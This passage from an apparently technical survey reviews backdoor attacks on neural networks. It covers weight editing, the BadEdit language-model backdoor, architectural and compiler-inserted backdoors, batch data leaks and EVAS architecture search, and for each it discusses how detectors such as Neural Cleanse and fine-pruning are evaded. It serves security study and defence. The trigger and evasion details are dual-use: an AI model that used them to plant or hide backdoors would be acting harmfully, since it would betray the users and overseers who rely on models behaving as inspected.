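| Image set and trigger | After fine-tuning: poisoned / handcrafted | After fine-pruning: poisoned / handcrafted |
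|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 97% / 98% | 69% / 96% |
| SVHN, random square | 97% / 97% | 80% / 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 90% / 95% | 95% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 82% / 88% | 93% / 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random square | 85% / 89% | 96% / 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 96% / 92% | 98% / 81% |

After fine-pruning, the handcrafted backdoors did better than the poisoned ones on SVHN, by 9 and 27 points, but worse on CIFAR-10, by 5 to 17 points. This is partly because fine-pruning lowered the success rates of the poisoned CIFAR-10 models by only 2 to 5 points, which made them a tougher comparison than the poisoned SVHN models.

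The computed triggers may account for the rest. On SVHN, the attackers edited the convolutional filters and avoided those that pruning would remove first. On CIFAR-10, they left the filters unchanged and fitted the trigger to them, so pruning could remove filters the trigger depended on. This would explain why the handcrafted backdoors weakened, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the computed trigger from that of the image set.

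The test also pruned only convolutional filters. The neurons that protect the backdoor from fine-tuning are in the fully connected layers, and they are inactive on clean images, which is the criterion fine-pruning uses to select neurons for removal. Pruning those layers too might remove more of the backdoor.

### Traces in the weights

A simple way to look for tampering is to plot all the weights in a layer. In a trained network they roughly follow a bell curve, and crude edits would show up as outliers. Hong and colleagues chose the network in which they had changed the largest share of the weights, a fully connected SVHN network, and compared its clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions. The weights in all three followed the curve closely. The check works only if edited weights have unusual values, but these edits stayed within the normal range and affected few neurons.

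The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors without first finding them. They added random noise to the weights until accuracy dropped by 5%, and the triggers still worked at least 98% of the time. Clipping, which cuts back the largest weights, weakened the backdoors more for the same drop in accuracy. Success rates then ranged from 86% to 100%, and were lowest for fully connected SVHN networks. The paper's main text gives "over 98%" for both defences, but the results in its appendix support this only for noise.

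Another test measured curvature, which is how sharply a network's error changes when its weights change. Curvature tends to be high on data the network has been trained to fit, so a model that has learned poisoned examples may have curvature about as high on triggered images as on clean ones. In an SVHN network poisoned with the checkerboard trigger, average curvature was 32.8 on clean images and 33.0 on triggered ones. In the handcrafted version, the averages were 34.1 and 10.6.

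The difference was less consistent elsewhere. With the square trigger, the poisoned and handcrafted SVHN networks had similar curvature on triggered images (15.3 and 17.9), and the measurements varied so much between samples that the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Fine-tuning the models first usually raised the curvature of the handcrafted ones, which could make them easier to detect, but lowered it in one case. The test also requires the defender to know the trigger, so it could only confirm a backdoor they already suspected.

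### Neural Cleanse and the size of the trigger

Hong and colleagues report that their backdoors evaded Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a suspiciously small pattern leading to one label. They ran it five times on each of several handcrafted MNIST models with checkerboard triggers of different sizes. With triggers larger than 12×12 pixels, it detected at most 10% of the backdoors, while the triggers still worked more than 98% of the time. The size of the triggers explains this evasion better than the handcrafting of the weights does.

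A 12×12 trigger covers about 18% of a 28×28 MNIST image. Wang and colleagues had already tested Neural Cleanse with larger triggers on models backdoored through training. On MNIST, they could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image. On traffic signs, detection failed once a white square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. Neural Cleanse therefore fails at almost the same relative trigger size whether the attacker edited the weights or poisoned the data.

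The choice of image set also made evasion easier. Hong and colleagues picked MNIST because Neural Cleanse had its best results there, but those results were for small triggers. According to Wang and colleagues, the largest detectable trigger depends on how much of an image has to change for the model to give it a label that has no backdoor. This amount tends to be smaller when there are few labels, and MNIST has only ten. On a set of faces with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image.

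Handcrafted backdoors also evaded Neural Cleanse when the trigger worked less often. The detector searches for a pattern that works on at least 99% of images, so it can miss a less reliable trigger. With an 8×8 trigger, the detection rate fell to 0% once the attack success rate fell to 93%. With a 4×4 trigger, the success rate had to fall to about half before the backdoor evaded detection, which suggests that Neural Cleanse could still find a handcrafted backdoor if its trigger was small and reliable.

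Poisoned backdoors can be unreliable too. One of the poisoned SVHN models in the same paper had a success rate of 93%, and the BadNets traffic-sign triggers were no more reliable. In their appendix on Neural Cleanse, Hong and colleagues attribute the evasion to the trigger's size and success rate, and they don't describe testing any poisoned models alongside the handcrafted ones. The result shows a weakness in the detector, but gives little reason to think that hand editing caused the evasion.

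Another experiment provides better evidence that trigger inversion finds less in edited models. Poisoning often creates unintended triggers, which are patterns other than the attacker's own that also activate the backdoor. Hong and colleagues searched for such patterns in poisoned and handcrafted models, starting from 16 test images each time, then added the patterns they found to the whole test set. In fully connected networks, patterns recovered from poisoned models produced the target label on 44% to 97% of images. Patterns from handcrafted models did so on 13% to 19%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from a useless pattern with ten labels.

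The gap narrowed in convolutional networks. On SVHN, the recovered patterns worked on 44% and 47% of images for poisoned models and on 20% and 23% for handcrafted ones. On CIFAR-10, the rates were almost the same, at 14% and 18% for poisoned models and 15% and 16% for handcrafted ones. These tests did not use Neural Cleanse to recover the patterns, so they don't show how that detector would perform on small triggers. They do suggest that the advantage of editing over poisoning depends on the network.

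Hong and colleagues think that training on poisoned examples creates a broad region of inputs that lead to the target label, which a search finds easily, while editing the weights creates a much narrower one. This fits what they found when they computed adversarial examples for ten poisoned and ten handcrafted models per image set. The poisoned models tended to misclassify these examples as the target label, but the handcrafted models showed no such bias.

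The handcrafted models were also 4 to 47 percentage points more accurate on adversarial examples. This need not mean that they are more robust, because these examples are found by following the network's gradients, and editing the weights may just make the gradients less informative. A user who tests a downloaded model this way could conclude from the higher score that it is unusually safe.

### Replacing part of a network

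*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) examines an attacker who knows the architecture of the victim's model but not its weights, and who can overwrite part of the model on the victim's device. Hong's method would not work for this attacker because it has to measure the neurons of the particular model first.

The attacker first trains a very narrow network, often only one channel wide, to output about 0 on ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, when the trigger is present. The attacker then overwrites an equally narrow slice of the victim's network with these weights, cuts the slice off from its neighbours by setting the connecting weights to 0, and links its output to the target label. The full network keeps the architecture the user expects. In VGG-16, a wide image classifier, the slice takes up less than 0.05%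 of the network's capacity.

This backdoor is less handmade than Hong's because training found the weights inside the slice. A person designed the procedure for inserting the slice and chose the patch used as the trigger in the main tests.

Qi and colleagues ran ten trials for each architecture and report the medians. Success rates were above 99% throughout, but the drop in clean accuracy depended heavily on the network. VGG-16 lost 0.24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.28 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. ResNet-101 lost 5.68 on ImageNet. MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones and similar devices, lost 9.37 on CIFAR-10 and 13.56 on ImageNet. A user who tested the MobileNet-V2 model would probably notice a drop that large.

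Wide networks may have spare capacity that compact ones lack, which would explain the pattern. The attacker cannot see which neurons matter and so chooses the slice arbitrarily. In a narrow network, that slice is more likely to contain neurons the model needs. The method also works with physical triggers. After training on randomly rotated, resized and brightened patterns, the slice responded to printed triggers at different distances and angles, including one seen through a beer glass.

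According to Qi and colleagues, the attack resisted both Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, but STRIP, which blends each input with others and checks whether the prediction changes, could sometimes detect fixed patches. A user who inspects a model before installing it will miss a backdoor added later. Comparing the installed file with a trusted copy would reveal an overwritten slice, but Qi and colleagues also demonstrated a version that changes the weights only as the model loads, leaving the file on disk unchanged.

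The replaced slice should leave a more distinctive trace than Hong's edits. A channel whose links to the rest of a layer are all exactly zero would be unusual in a normally trained network, and a defender could look for one without knowing the trigger. A plot of all the weights in the layer might not reveal the slice, because it is small.

### Editing the memory of a language model

Language models have far more weights than these image classifiers, and their input is text, so a neuron can't detect a trigger in the corner of an image. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) inserts the backdoor using knowledge editing, a family of techniques developed to correct individual facts in a language model without retraining it.

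Knowledge editing treats some of a model's layers as a memory made of keys and values. In the sentence "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", the key k is the list of numbers that represents "CEO of Apple" inside the model, and the value v is the list that leads the model to produce "Tim Cook". A weight matrix W turns the key into the value, so v = Wk. To change the fact, an editor adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key gives a new value.

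A simplified case shows why this need not disturb other knowledge. Let k* be the key for the fact in question, scaled to length 1, and let r be the difference between the new value and the old one. If the editor sets Δ = r·k*ᵀ, any key k now produces

(W + Δ)k = Wk + r(k*·k)

The product k*·k measures how closely the directions of the two keys match. For k* itself, the product is 1, so the output changes by the full r. For an unrelated key at right angles to k*, it is 0 and the output does not change. If the product is 0.05, the output changes by a twentieth of r. A small product reduces the effect on other inputs, as the negative bias does in the toy neuron, but does not always cancel it.

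A backdoor is harder to insert than a fact because the trigger has to work in any sentence, and the model's representation of a word depends on the words around it. One key is therefore not enough. Li and colleagues put the trigger into 15 examples, took a key and a target value from each, and looked for a change that satisfies all of them while preserving what the model already knew. In their notation, K and V hold the existing keys and values, K_b and V_b hold those for the backdoor, and the ideal Δ minimises

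‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

The first term penalises damage to existing knowledge and the second penalises failures of the backdoor. Minimising both at once proved too difficult, so BadEdit calculates one weight change for triggered examples and another for clean examples of the same task, then adds them. A person chooses the triggers, which are rare words or phrases that users are unlikely to type and that later fine-tuning is unlikely to affect. An optimisation finds the target values and a formula then gives the weight changes, so here too the handcrafting is mainly in the design of the procedure.

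Li and colleagues first poisoned GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, by ordinary fine-tuning, the method they wanted to improve on. The model had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the trigger made it answer "negative". The attack success rate was 99.4% with all 67,349 available examples and 73.7% with only 15. As a side effect, performance on an unrelated question-answering test fell sharply, by 29% with the full set and by 25% with 15 examples.

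BadEdit also used 15 examples and took about 120 seconds, compared with 200 seconds for fine-tuning on the same number. Li and colleagues report success rates close to 100%, little effect on other tasks, and backdoors that survived later fine-tuning. With so few examples, speed is a minor advantage. Reliability and avoiding damage to unrelated abilities are larger ones, since such damage is what would most likely make a user suspicious.

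Direct editing therefore also works on language models, though the method differs from the one Hong and colleagues used. It should also leave a different trace. The changes affect only a few layers and, because they come from a small number of keys, lie along a limited set of directions. Someone with the original model could subtract its weights from those of the suspect model and look for this pattern, but a user who has only the edited model cannot.

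Later scanners for language models have mostly been tested on backdoors added by fine-tuning. The 2026 scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues and the weight scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* both detected these well, but their published detection rates do not show how well they would detect BadEdit. BadEdit does not train the model on its examples in the usual way, so it may leave fewer memorised examples for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner to find. The weight scan might detect BadEdit even more easily than fine-tuning, because BadEdit's changes are concentrated in a few layers.

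## How is a backdoor designed into a model's architecture?

A backdoor in the architecture can survive even if the user discards the model's weights and retrains it from scratch, because the part that recognises the trigger has no weights. It consists of operations that training does not change, such as taking the average or maximum of a group of numbers.

### Why training does not remove it

Suppose a designer adds a branch to an image classifier that runs from the original image to one of the later layers. The branch outputs 0 on ordinary images and a large number when the trigger is present, and the later layer adds this output to its own values. Training on clean images therefore proceeds as it would without the branch. Although the user ends up with entirely new weights, a triggered image still sends a large number into a layer whose weights were not trained on such values, and the prediction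 goes wrong.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that the branch has to take the image itself as input. After a few layers, the network has turned the image into numbers whose meaning depends on the weights, and the attacker can't know what weights the user's training will produce. Branches that took these numbers as input consistently failed, even when the researchers retrained the network on the same data, because the filters ended up in different positions.

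The branch's output also has to stay small on clean images. If it often outputs a large number during training, the network makes mistakes and training corrects them. The other weights can learn to compute the same number and subtract it, which disables the backdoor.

A defender can check for an architectural backdoor by looking for a weight-free path from the input to a late layer. Finding one does not prove tampering, since many ordinary networks also have connections that skip layers.

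### The checkerboard design

Bober-Irizar and colleagues first built their backdoor into AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet's convolutional layers feed into a pooling step, which shrinks the data to a fixed size before it reaches the fully connected layers. The researchers replaced this step with a version that also receives the original image and adds the output of a trigger branch. Their first branch was designed to detect a small white square, but ordinary white areas could also activate it.

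The second branch is meant to detect a 3×3 checkerboard. It measures how much of a small region is very bright and how much is very dark, then multiplies the two. In a simplified version that just counts pixels, a checkerboard with five white pixels and four black ones scores 5/9 × 4/9 ≈ 0.25, and an all-white region scores 1 × 0 = 0. A sharp edge with six white pixels and three black ones scores 6/9 × 3/9 ≈ 0.22, almost as much as the checkerboard. The branch therefore responds to black and white pixels close together, not only to checkerboards. The real version gives far more weight to extreme pixel values, so the softer edges in most photographs have little effect.

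The table compares the design with data poisoning and weight editing. Low accuracy with the trigger means the attack worked. The percentages are for CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Effect of trigger after retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | Not applicable |
| Data poisoning (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% | No more than in a clean network |
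| Weight editing | 77.0% | 19.6% | No more than in a clean network |
| Checkerboard architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Accuracy falls to chance |

The percentages somewhat overstate how well all three attacks typically work, because the researchers trained 50 models for each attack and reported the one that responded most strongly to the trigger while keeping at least 75% clean accuracy. An attacker who supplies a finished model could make the same selection, but one who supplies only the design could not.

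In the main retraining test, the attacker trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. The defender then wiped its weights and trained it to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. Over 50 repetitions, the trigger cut the accuracy of networks with the altered architecture about eightfold, to the level of guessing. In the examples Bober-Irizar and colleagues show, the network labelled every marked face as Will Smith. Accuracy on clean images also fell modestly. The trigger still worked after retraining on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

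The other two attacks were bound to fail this test, so fine-tuning makes a fairer comparison. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The architectural backdoor kept working, while the poisoned one faded gradually and the one made by editing weights disappeared after one pass through the data.

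The last result conflicts with Hong and colleagues' finding that edited weights usually withstood fine-tuning better than poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the original task, whereas moving to a new set of images probably changes the weights more. The edited models in this comparison also seem to have been weaker from the start. On CIFAR-10, editing lowered clean accuracy by more than 4 percentage points, compared with at most 3 in Hong and colleagues' experiments. The conflict does not affect the architectural result, but it means the ranking of the other two attacks depends on the test.

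The checkerboard design gives the attacker little control. The branch recognises only one kind of pattern, and the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the network will give, because the final layer treats all labels alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a version that feeds the branch into a single output. After retraining on CIFAR-10, it produced the chosen label 100% of the time, whichever label they picked. But an inspector can spot this unusual final layer more easily, so they concentrated on the untargeted version.

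### Triggers of the attacker's choice

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) set out to remove these limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*. They treat a trigger as a logical condition. The four-pixel checkerboard from the earlier toy neuron example becomes "top left is bright AND bottom right is bright AND top right is NOT bright AND bottom left is NOT bright". A designer can build any such condition by combining enough NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Langford and colleagues made the gates from standard network operations that have no weights. The combined branch, d, outputs exactly 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not.

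They also proved that such a backdoor survives any amount of retraining. In the simplest case, the design multiplies the output of the normal network, f(x), by a factor that depends on the branch:

output = (1 − d(x)) · f(x)

On a clean image, d(x) is 0 and the output is f(x). On a triggered image, d(x) is 1 and every output is 0, whatever the weights in f are. The network would also learn nothing from retraining on triggered images with correct labels, because the factor of 0 blocks the error signal that training uses to adjust the weights. Other versions raise the score of a label the attacker has chosen.

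Langford and colleagues describe 12 designs, which differ in how they recognise the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker has a particular target. Some send the signal along a separate path, while others pass it through the network's own layers. Designs that split the backdoor between several partial branches at different depths may be the hardest to find. On CIFAR-10, all 12 had a 100% attack success rate and none lowered clean accuracy.

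The researchers also trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random starting point, and the resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical, so a detector that examines only the weights cannot distinguish them. The backdoors do leave traces in the network's design and running time. Eleven of the designs made the network 3.5% to 8% slower, and the other made it more than 100 times slower. Ten added between 6 and 22 lines to the code that defines the network, and the other two added more than 100.

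All these measurements used the checkerboard trigger. The claim that the method works for any pattern is based on the logic of the gates, which is convincing when the attacker controls the exact pixel values. It is less clear that an exact condition would work on a physical object. Langford and colleagues give the example of a driver who puts a sticker next to a number plate to fool a camera. The camera would record the sticker slightly differently each time, and the experiments did not test the backdoor under such variation.

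Defenders could not list and ban every combination of operations that makes up a gate. A random search using just four operations found 1,067 exact versions of a NAND gate and 7,709 approximate ones, and the number grows steeply with more operations. Banning every sequence of operations without weights would also block some legitimate designs.

A more promising defence puts a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. The first layer changes the image before the branch receives it, so the attacker no longer knows which pattern will activate the branch. Langford and colleagues found that this disrupted their backdoors with only a small loss of accuracy. However, the branch remains, and some other input may activate it.

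### Do people notice the added components?

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral students. The researchers wrote six new backdoored designs for the study and tried to make them hard to spot.

In the first part, participants knew nothing about backdoors. They had a minute to look at the code for each network in a pair, and said which network they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored network 12 times out of 36. Their reasons were mostly about simplicity, coding style and familiarity. The few who commented on the malicious code soon dismissed it.

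In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor is and warned that the networks might contain one. Participants then had two minutes to examine each network and point out anything suspicious. They identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 viewings (37%), but were unsure in about half of those cases. They also found something suspicious in 10 of 25 viewings of clean networks (40%). The harmless code they suspected most often was a standard snippet that downloads trained weights from a link.

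Participants found the backdoors in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 in 8 of 11 viewings, but those in the other four networks in only 3 of 19. One of the harder backdoors to find relied on letters from other alphabets that look like an "x". Only one of the six people who saw this network identified the backdoor, even though the editing software displayed a warning about unusual characters.

Childress and colleagues describe the participants as professional reviewers, which overstates what the study can show. None of the participants was reviewing code as a job, and two minutes is a short time to review a file that may run to hundreds of lines. Langford and colleagues say the sample is too small for statistical inference and call the results anecdotal. The study shows that a quick look is unreliable, but not how often a careful security review would fail. Childress and colleagues also credit the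 work with a 96.2% success rate after retraining on ImageNet, but the 2024 paper reports neither that figure nor that experiment.

In January 2024, the researchers gave the same six designs to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 missed nearly all of the backdoors. Google's Bard found about half when they asked it directly, but it also flagged clean networks as suspicious. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

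Some common automated inspection tools draw only the components that have weights, so they leave out most architectural backdoors. Langford and colleagues recommend checking the model's graph after compilation and optimisation, although a complicated but harmless graph can look like it contains a backdoor.

### Components added by a compiler

In ImpNet, the compiler adds the backdoor while it turns the graph into machine code, so checking the graph does not help. Clifford and colleagues altered a compiler to add operations that check the input for the trigger and choose between the normal output and the attacker's. The attack succeeded every time and had no effect on clean inputs.

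The trigger is an exact pattern of repeated values, which can be too faint to see in an image or can consist of the spacing between ordinary words. The image version covers 10×10 pixels in three colour channels. Each of the 300 values either matches a reference value or does not, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. Ordinary test images are unlikely to contain the right one, and a search is unlikely to find it. The text version has only about 2²² possible patterns, but the researchers still found no accidental match in all of Wikipedia.

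To see what trace the backdoor leaves, Clifford and colleagues converted a compiled language model back into readable code. The overall structure looked the same, but one function of about 12,000 lines had grown by about 600 and now called three extra functions, with names that gave clues to their purpose. A defender can't rely on names, because 114 functions in the same file had none. The researchers conclude that finding such a backdoor in a compiled file is intractable in general, but possible for someone who already knows exactly how the attack works.

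A user could run each input twice, once with a little random noise added to break the trigger's exact pattern. Very different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and an attacker might design a trigger that still works with noise. Clifford and colleagues instead argue for provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of where every part came from and how the compiler produced the final file. A digital signature is not enough, because it confirms who supplied the file but not that the supplier's tools were clean.

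### Leaks between users in one batch

The backdoors described so far make a model give the wrong answer to an input that contains the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents one that affects other people's requests. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's request.

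Küchler and colleagues added a few operations to a language model's graph that break the separation between users' requests. When the attacker's prompt contains the trigger, the model copies data between positions in the batch, so the attacker can receive another user's answer or replace that answer with one of their own. Once the trigger is recognised, the copying always works. Another version pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction while it handles the victim's request, for example towards refusing to answer. This version is less predictable, but it can also make the model repeat the victim's prompt, which copying the answers can't reveal.

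Many backdoor tests are designed for triggers that change the answer to the input containing them, and they usually run one input at a time. Such a test would not detect an attack that copies another user's answer, because a batch with only one request has no other answer to copy.

The proposed defence uses information flow control, an established computer security technique that tracks which data can influence which results. Küchler and colleagues' program follows each user's data through the operations in the graph and tries to prove that none of it can affect another user's output. If the proof succeeds, the graph can't leak data between users. The program doesn't need to know the trigger, so this holds however well an attacker has hidden it.

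The proof covers only leaks between users. A design that misclassifies the attacker's own images would pass because it keeps users separate. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, so it would not cover operations that a malicious compiler added later.

Küchler and colleagues ran the program on models from Hugging Face and found more than 200 that leaked information between users, which they describe as unintended. The cause was dynamic quantization, which saves computing time by rounding numbers to a limited set of levels that depends on the largest value present.

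An example shows how this mixes users' data. Suppose the model rounds each value to one of 127 evenly spaced levels above 0, up to the largest value in the batch. If the largest value is 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, and a value of 0.33 in one user's request becomes 0.331. If another user's request produces a value of 10, the levels are about 0.079 apart, and the same 0.33 becomes 0.315. The second user's data has unintentionally changed the first user's calculation slightly.

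### What scans of public models have found

The 352,000 findings on Hugging Face came from Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI. It examined models in 1.41 million repositories, and its findings concern 51,700 models. Later in their survey, Childress and colleagues report only that new detection rules had identified some additional structures resembling architectural backdoors, although their introduction can give the impression that all the findings were of this kind. The total is therefore not an estimate of how common architectural backdoors are.

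Guardian labels one of the flagged files, the publicly available SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues treat such a label only as grounds for suspicion. The 200 leaking models are a good reason for this caution, because in them an ordinary efficiency measure broke the same rule that an attacker would break.

Attackers have reached the software that people use to build neural networks. In late 2022, the developers of PyTorch, one of the most widely used frameworks, discovered a compromised component in its nightly test builds, and many users had to reinstall it. The attack targeted ordinary software rather than a network's design, but someone with similar access could alter a design or a compiler. To confirm that a flagged model contains a backdoor introduced this way, an analyst would have to find an input that activates the suspicious branch and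 show that the resulting behaviour serves no legitimate purpose.

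## Can automated search find architectures that are easy to exploit?

A designer who adds a backdoor to an architecture has to add operations, which a defender can look for. An attacker could avoid this by using a program to search for an ordinary design that is unusually easy to fool. Pang and colleagues call their version of this attack EVAS, short for "exploitable and vulnerable arch search". The fullest account is *The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of *Neural Architectural Backdoors*.

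### How architecture search works

Neural architecture search automates network design. It needs a set of allowed designs, a way of moving from one design to another, and a measure of how good each one is. Many searches design only a small unit, called a cell, and build the network by repeating it.

EVAS searches an existing collection of designs called NATS-Bench. Each design is defined by a cell with four nodes, where data collects, and six connections between them. Each connection uses one of five operators. Two are convolutions, which apply small learned filters. The other three average neighbouring values, pass the data on unchanged (a skip connection) or pass nothing on. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible designs, all built from standard parts.

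Searching for an architecture takes a lot of compute, so users may prefer one that someone else has found. The EVAS attacker publishes such an architecture but has no influence over the training data or the weights. The user trains the network on clean images.

The attacker still needs a trigger. Pang and colleagues chose input-aware triggers, which a generator computes separately for each image. A universal trigger would need a hand-designed detector inside the network, like the checkerboard branch, and the search space contains no such detector.

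### Scoring a design before training it

The direct way to measure a design's weakness is to train the network on clean images, then train a generator to attack it and count how often the attack works. Repeating this for thousands of designs would be slow. EVAS instead estimates how easily a generator could learn to attack each design, without training the network or the generator.

The estimate treats the generator and the target network as one long network in which only the generator can learn. For every weight in the generator, a program calculates how far a tiny change in that weight would move each of the target's outputs. These numbers form a table J, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. The neural tangent kernel is

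Θ = J·Jᵀ

Each entry in Θ compares two rows of J. It therefore measures how much a training step that changes one output also changes another.

The generator's error, meaning the gap between the outputs the attacker wants and the outputs the target gives, can be split into separate components. Training reduces these at different speeds, which are proportional to numbers called the eigenvalues of Θ. The score is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest:

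κ = λ_max / λ_min

This ratio matters because one step size has to suit every component, and training overshoots if the steps are too large for the fastest one. A step just large enough to remove all of the fastest component's error removes a fraction 1/κ of the slowest component's error. After ten such steps, about 6% of the slowest component's error remains if the condition number κ is 4 (0.75¹⁰), compared with about 60% if it is 20 (0.95¹⁰). A low score therefore means the generator should learn quickly.

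This reasoning is exact only for infinitely wide networks, in which the kernel stays the same during training. In a real network the kernel changes, so its initial value is only a guide. EVAS also gives the target random weights when it calculates the score, and averages the score over many sets of them. The average should reflect the architecture more than any particular weights, which is useful to an attacker who can't know the user's final weights. But this also assumes that an architecture that is easy to attack with random weights will still be easy to attack after training.

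The search is a simple form of evolution. It starts with a pool of random designs. At each step, it copies a design with a low score, changes one of the copy's operators at random and discards the oldest design in the pool. Low scores gradually become more common.

### How often the attack worked

Pang and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-10 and used one of the resulting designs in all their main experiments. They compared it with ResNet18, a standard architecture designed by people, and with two random designs from the same search space. They also used CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet16, which has very small images in 120 classes. The table gives attack success rates.

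| Image set and test | EVAS design | ResNet18 | Random design 1 | Random design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original weights | 81.5% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning | 74.4% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, after retraining from scratch | 64.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100, original weights | 61.0% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100, after retraining from scratch | 49.5% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 39.2% |
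| ImageNet16, original weights | 55.8% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 32.2% |

The EVAS design was the most vulnerable in every row. This held even on image sets that the search never used, which is good evidence that the weakness comes from the architecture and not just from one trained network.

The often-quoted 81.5% success rate comes from a test in which the attacker trained the generator against the victim's own network, weights included. An attacker who supplies only a design does not have those weights, so the retraining test is more relevant. For that test, Pang and colleagues kept the old generator but gave the network new random weights and trained it again. The success rate was then 64.6% on CIFAR-10 and 49.5% on CIFAR-100.

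They suggest that the EVAS design did better after retraining because weaknesses in an architecture are less sensitive to changes in the weights. The random designs complicate this explanation, because their success rates fell less than the EVAS design's even though nobody had selected them for weakness. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell by 17 percentage points for the EVAS design and 29 for ResNet18, but by only 14 and 2 for the random designs. The EVAS design had the highest success rate after retraining mainly because its rate was so much higher than theirs before retraining.

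It also has lower clean accuracy than ResNet18, with 94.3% versus 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% versus 78.1% on CIFAR-100. This is a practical drawback because the attack depends on users adopting a published design for its performance, and a user who compared these two would probably choose ResNet18.

In another test, the attacker also poisoned 0.01% of the fine-tuning examples with triggers, which would be five images in a set of 50,000. The success rate rose to about 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues report this result only for the EVAS design, so it is unclear how much the architecture contributed. The attack also no longer depends on the design alone, since adding examples makes it a data-poisoning attack as well.

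### How well the score predicts weakness

To test the score, Pang and colleagues trained a network and a generator for each of 900 random designs and compared the attack success rates with the scores. They describe a strong negative correlation, meaning that designs with lower scores were easier to attack, and show it in a scatter plot without giving a coefficient.

They do give exact figures for 25 closely related designs, made by varying two connections in the EVAS design. The EVAS design has the lowest score, 3.48, and the highest attack success rate. But the design with the next-lowest score, 3.68, had a success rate of only 46.8%, while one that scored 19.43 reached 52.5%. In 205 of the 300 possible pairs (68%), the design with the lower score was easier to attack, compared with about half expected by chance. The score is therefore useful, at least among these designs, but too noisy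 to identify a weak design without testing a real attack.

The weakness is fragile and is not shared by a broad family of designs with an obvious common feature. Pang and colleagues switched each of five connections in the design between two convolution sizes, giving 32 versions. Success rates ranged from 48.5% to 87.1%, with a median of about 58%, close to ResNet18's 59.7%. The five versions that differ from the most vulnerable one by a single operator all fell between 48% and 60%.

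The most vulnerable version has the same clean accuracy (94.26%) as the EVAS design in the main results, so it may be the same network. If it is, two measurements of its success rate differed by more than 5 points. Repeated runs would show how much of the variation is noise, but the paper gives a single figure for each design.

Pang and colleagues suggest that particular combinations of convolutions create "shortcuts" that recognise trigger patterns, but they leave the causes to future work. They also made heatmaps of the parts of each image that the networks relied on. The EVAS design's heatmaps overlapped with the random designs' heatmaps about as much as the random designs' overlapped with each other (0.60 and 0.61 compared with 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match), so the heatmaps do not explain why the EVAS design is weak.

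### What the detectors found

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a suspiciously small universal trigger, gave the EVAS models anomaly indices of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.62 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on ImageNet16, all well below its threshold of 2. STRIP, which blends inputs and checks whether the prediction stays the same, had a ROC-AUC between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

These results mainly reflect the triggers, so they are weak evidence about the search. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Pang and colleagues ran both detectors on the other three architectures, each with a generator trained to attack it. Neural Cleanse gave ResNet18 an index of 1.11 and the random designs 1.13 and 1.51. STRIP scored 0.49, 0.52 and 0.51 on the same three. Both detectors failed on every architecture, which the researchers attribute mainly to the input-aware triggers.

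Whether Neural Cleanse failed is also debatable. It inspects the model, and these models had learned only from clean images. Passing an ordinary ResNet18 that nobody has tampered with is correct. Its result for the EVAS model is an error only if that model contains a backdoor, which is disputed. STRIP's failure is clearer, because it examines the altered images and could not tell them from clean ones.

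Pang and colleagues write that fine-pruning, which removes rarely used neurons, affected the EVAS design even less than ResNet18, but this is true only on CIFAR-100.

| Image set | EVAS design: before / after fine-pruning | ResNet18: before / after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% / 72.6% | 59.7% / 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0% / 54.6% | 53.5% / 38.5% |
| ImageNet16 | 55.8% / 32.6% | 42.3% / 27.6% |

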